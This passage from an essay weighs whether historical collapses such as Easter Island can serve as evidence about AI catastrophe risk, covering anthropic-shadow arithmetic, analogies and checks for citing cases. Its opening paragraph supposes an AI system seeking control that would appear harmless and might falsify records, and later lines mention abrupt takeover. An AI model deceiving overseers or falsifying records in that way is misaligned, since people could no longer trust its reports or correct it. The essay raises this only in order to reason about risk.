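The difference between an environmental cause and an AI system seeking control matters most for warning signs. A drying lake leaves the same sediment whether or not anyone is watching, but such an AI system would have a reason to look harmless and might be able to falsify the records, so a reassuring record would be weak evidence of safety. Signs from past collapses are also hard to apply to AI. Slow recovery from shocks, which preceded several Pueblo transformations, is general enough to look for elsewhere, but it may give no warning of a sudden external shock, which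 an abrupt takeover might resemble.

Past collapses can't support any claim about how often AI causes disasters, since none of those societies had AI. The collapses that get studied are not a fair sample of past collapses either. *Climate, peace, and conflict* (White, Collet and colleagues, 2025) points out that historical case studies usually start from an exceptional climate event or outcome, so they may not represent the typical link between climate and conflict.

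### The defence from large stakes

Defenders of collapse comparisons can reply that an outcome as bad as human extinction deserves attention even if it is rare and the examples are biased. This is a sound argument for precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000 units. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%, or above 0.0001% if the loss is 1 million units. Larger stakes make the safeguard worth buying at a lower probability of loss, but they don't make the loss more likely.

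Citing Easter Island's collapse doesn't change the probability that AI is dangerous unless the case reveals a mechanism that also operates in AI development. A writer looking for a dramatic collapse would find one whether AI was dangerous or safe, so the citation is otherwise equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The defence also depends on the safeguard working. If the safeguard prevented the loss only one time in ten, the threshold would be ten times higher. The stakes are also enormous for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so high stakes alone don't determine which danger should get the money.

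Steel and colleagues use the defence well. They argue that nobody has a solid basis for dismissing the worst climate scenarios as too unlikely to consider, but they say that the scenarios are not predictions. They conclude that scientists should study both how collapse might happen and cases of successful adaptation. For example, people in cities on sinking land have often built sea defences and stayed. A writer on AI could make the same argument without claiming that any past collapse makes disaster more likely.

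### The defence from missing observers

Nobody could find evidence that humanity had gone extinct, because nobody would be left to find it, so a record without an extinction may prove little. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) turned this idea into a calculation in *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose that a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Of the 550 planets with people to examine the rocks, 50, or 9%, would have had an eruption. Anyone who took 9% as the true risk of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

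In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it:

share of inhabited planets that had the catastrophe = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, however high P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the risk of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. His main objection is that long survival is itself evidence of low risk. For example, suppose that a planet's rocks show one eruption in ten periods of a million years each, and that the true risk of an eruption in each period is either 10% or 50%. As before, the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

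| | If the risk is 10% a period | If the risk is 50% a period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all ten periods | 38.9% | 0.25% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.1% |

If we take survival as given, a record of one eruption favours the higher risk by almost four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues had in mind. But survival itself favours the lower risk by more than 150 to one. Together they favour the lower risk by about 40 to one, exactly as the record alone would if eruptions never killed anyone.

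Thomas argues that people can count their own survival as evidence that the risk is low. A defender of the original argument could object that they could not have observed anything else. In response, Thomas imagines a Martian, whose existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes. The Martian can clearly treat life's survival on Earth as evidence of low risk, and someone on Earth who knows the same facts about the eruptions should reach the same estimate.

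He also compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow it learns almost nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had picked the ten when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The disagreement is over which group humanity resembles. Thomas seems to have the better argument, though he admits that it rests on disputed views about how people should reason from their own existence.

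The dispute hardly matters for AI. Ćirković and colleagues limit the bias to dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from Earth's own record. They add that people can generally learn little about human-made dangers from deep history. A past without an AI catastrophe is uninformative simply because earlier societies had no AI.

The argument also doesn't help anyone who cites the Maya or the Norse. Humanity was certain to survive a local collapse, so Q is 1 and the formula gives P, with no bias to correct. The defence is a fair answer to someone who says that humanity will never go extinct because it never has. It gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous, or that a biased list of collapses is better evidence than it looks.

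### The defence that history is only an illustration

A writer can also say that the case about AI is based on direct evidence and that the collapse only illustrates it. This is the most reasonable of the three defences, but it leaves open what the illustration adds.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction to AI. Rival states would deter each other from seizing the lead by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Another work draws a warning from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the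 plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a treaty that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason.

Some collapses can support an argument about AI risk by giving readers a concept they can look for elsewhere. The story of the Abbasid tax collectors, for example, illustrates a remedy that makes the next shortfall worse. The warning "Easter Island fell, and so might we" conveys a mood but little else that readers can use.

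Hatz's review also has a selection bias, because it excluded works that made no recommendations for AI. It would therefore miss an author who examined the nuclear comparison and drew no recommendations from it. The review is good evidence of the effects the analogy can have, but not of how often it misleads people.

Illustrations also influence opinions. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) describes a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned more towards law and order, while those who read "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law and order, but a writer can't assume that calling an example an illustration stops it from affecting what readers believe.

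An invented island would illustrate a mechanism as clearly as a real one. Writers prefer real islands because readers give more weight to things that happened. That is a legitimate reason, but it means the example serves as evidence, so the writer is responsible for whether it is true.

### Survival doesn't show that AI is safe

Sceptics can also misuse history, for example by arguing that people survived droughts, plagues and frightening new machines, so they will survive AI. Cases of survival can be picked as selectively as cases of collapse, as Degroot's search for examples of resilience showed, and none of the survivors faced advanced AI. Steel and colleagues similarly warn that the rarity of collapses caused by climate alone may be a poor guide to a future outside the stable conditions of the past.

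The strongest evidence from survival concerns natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant 1 in 14,000 chance of ending it each year, the odds of lasting that long would have been roughly one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower.

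They also tested whether missing observers could have distorted this result. In most of their models the distortion was small, because if the risk had been very high, the few species to develop science would have done so unusually early and would see only a short past. The distortion was severe only when science always took almost the same long time to develop, which they consider implausible. But they say that no such guarantee applies to dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war.

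By the same reasoning, the record of AI so far proves little. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 44% a year, the chance of avoiding one for four years would have been 0.56⁴, or about 10%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore fairly good evidence against a yearly risk above 44%, but little evidence for or against a risk of 5% or 0.01%. Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant as the systems become more capable.

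Societies that survived can still support claims about mechanism, under the same conditions as those that collapsed. Grain stores helped the early Qing state keep failed harvests from causing unrest. The counterpart for AI might be keeping enough trained staff to run a hospital or a power grid without it. A writer making that argument would need evidence that such staff could take over in time, which the Qing granaries can't provide.

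### Checks to make before citing a case

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, electricity and nuclear weapons, and lists several risks of using them carelessly. Choosing one analogy hides the others. It may also miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one that isn't there, and it can keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms. The first of these is selection bias in another form. Together with the problems of the famous collapses, these risks suggest six checks:

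1. Decide whether the case is meant to show that something is possible, how it happens, what predicts it, or how common it is.
2. Find out what specialists think now, especially if the story comes from a popular book.
3. Say why you chose this case, and name a comparable one that ended differently.
4. List the conditions that made the mechanism work, and look for each of them in AI development.
5. Name the biggest difference from AI, and say whether it makes the danger look larger or smaller.
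6. Delete the case and reread the argument. If it now seems weaker, the case was serving as evidence and has to pass the other five checks.

The third check is easy but rarely made. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying on nuclear arms control: its stakes are comparable, it has the longest record of rival superpowers successfully building trust, and people in AI already know its ideas. The paper also names alternatives it set aside, such as chemical weapons treaties, and acknowledges that no analogy fits perfectly. Because the paper explains its choice, readers can see that the second reason selects a case partly for its success. The case can therefore show that rivals are able to agree on controls, but not that they usually do.

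Research on European witch trials, summarised by White and colleagues, shows why the third and fourth checks belong together. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, prosecutions in central Europe tended to rise after cold summers, as farming communities looked for someone to blame for hail and failed crops. Accusations gained little ground in France or the Dutch Republic, which had stable and complex administrations. The comparison suggests that hardship is more likely to lead to persecution where the authorities are too weak to resist local pressure. A writer who looked only at central Europe might miss this and conclude that bad weather causes witch-hunts. A writer who made the comparison could look for the same weakness in a modern state facing unrest over AI.

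White and colleagues also warn that a shock can cause harm far from where it hits. Between 1776 and 1851, droughts in China were centred on the north, but conflicts clustered in thinly populated regions that had taken in many poor migrants. Someone who looked for AI's effects only in the industries that use it could miss harm elsewhere.

### One sentence about Easter Island

The checks can be tried on an invented sentence of a familiar kind:

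> The people of Easter Island cut down their last tree and destroyed themselves, and with AI we are making the same mistake.

It fails the second check, because the genetic evidence counts strongly against a crash on the scale the story needs, and nobody knows whether anyone felled the last palm. It also fails the fourth, because "the same mistake" assumes a shared mechanism without naming one. And it turns a single case into a forecast. A version that stays within the evidence would be:

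The people of Easter Island cleared trees and brought rats to the island, and together these destroyed its forest. The loss was lasting, and the islanders may never have intended it. Judging whether AI could cause a similar loss requires evidence about AI.

The new version keeps the deforestation and both of its likely main causes. It leaves out the collapse and any claim about how likely a disaster is. The word "may" is necessary because no record survives of what the islanders intended.

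The revised sentence could introduce an argument about gradual loss of control. Easter Island is better left out of an argument about AI takeover, because the case involves no agent planning to take control.
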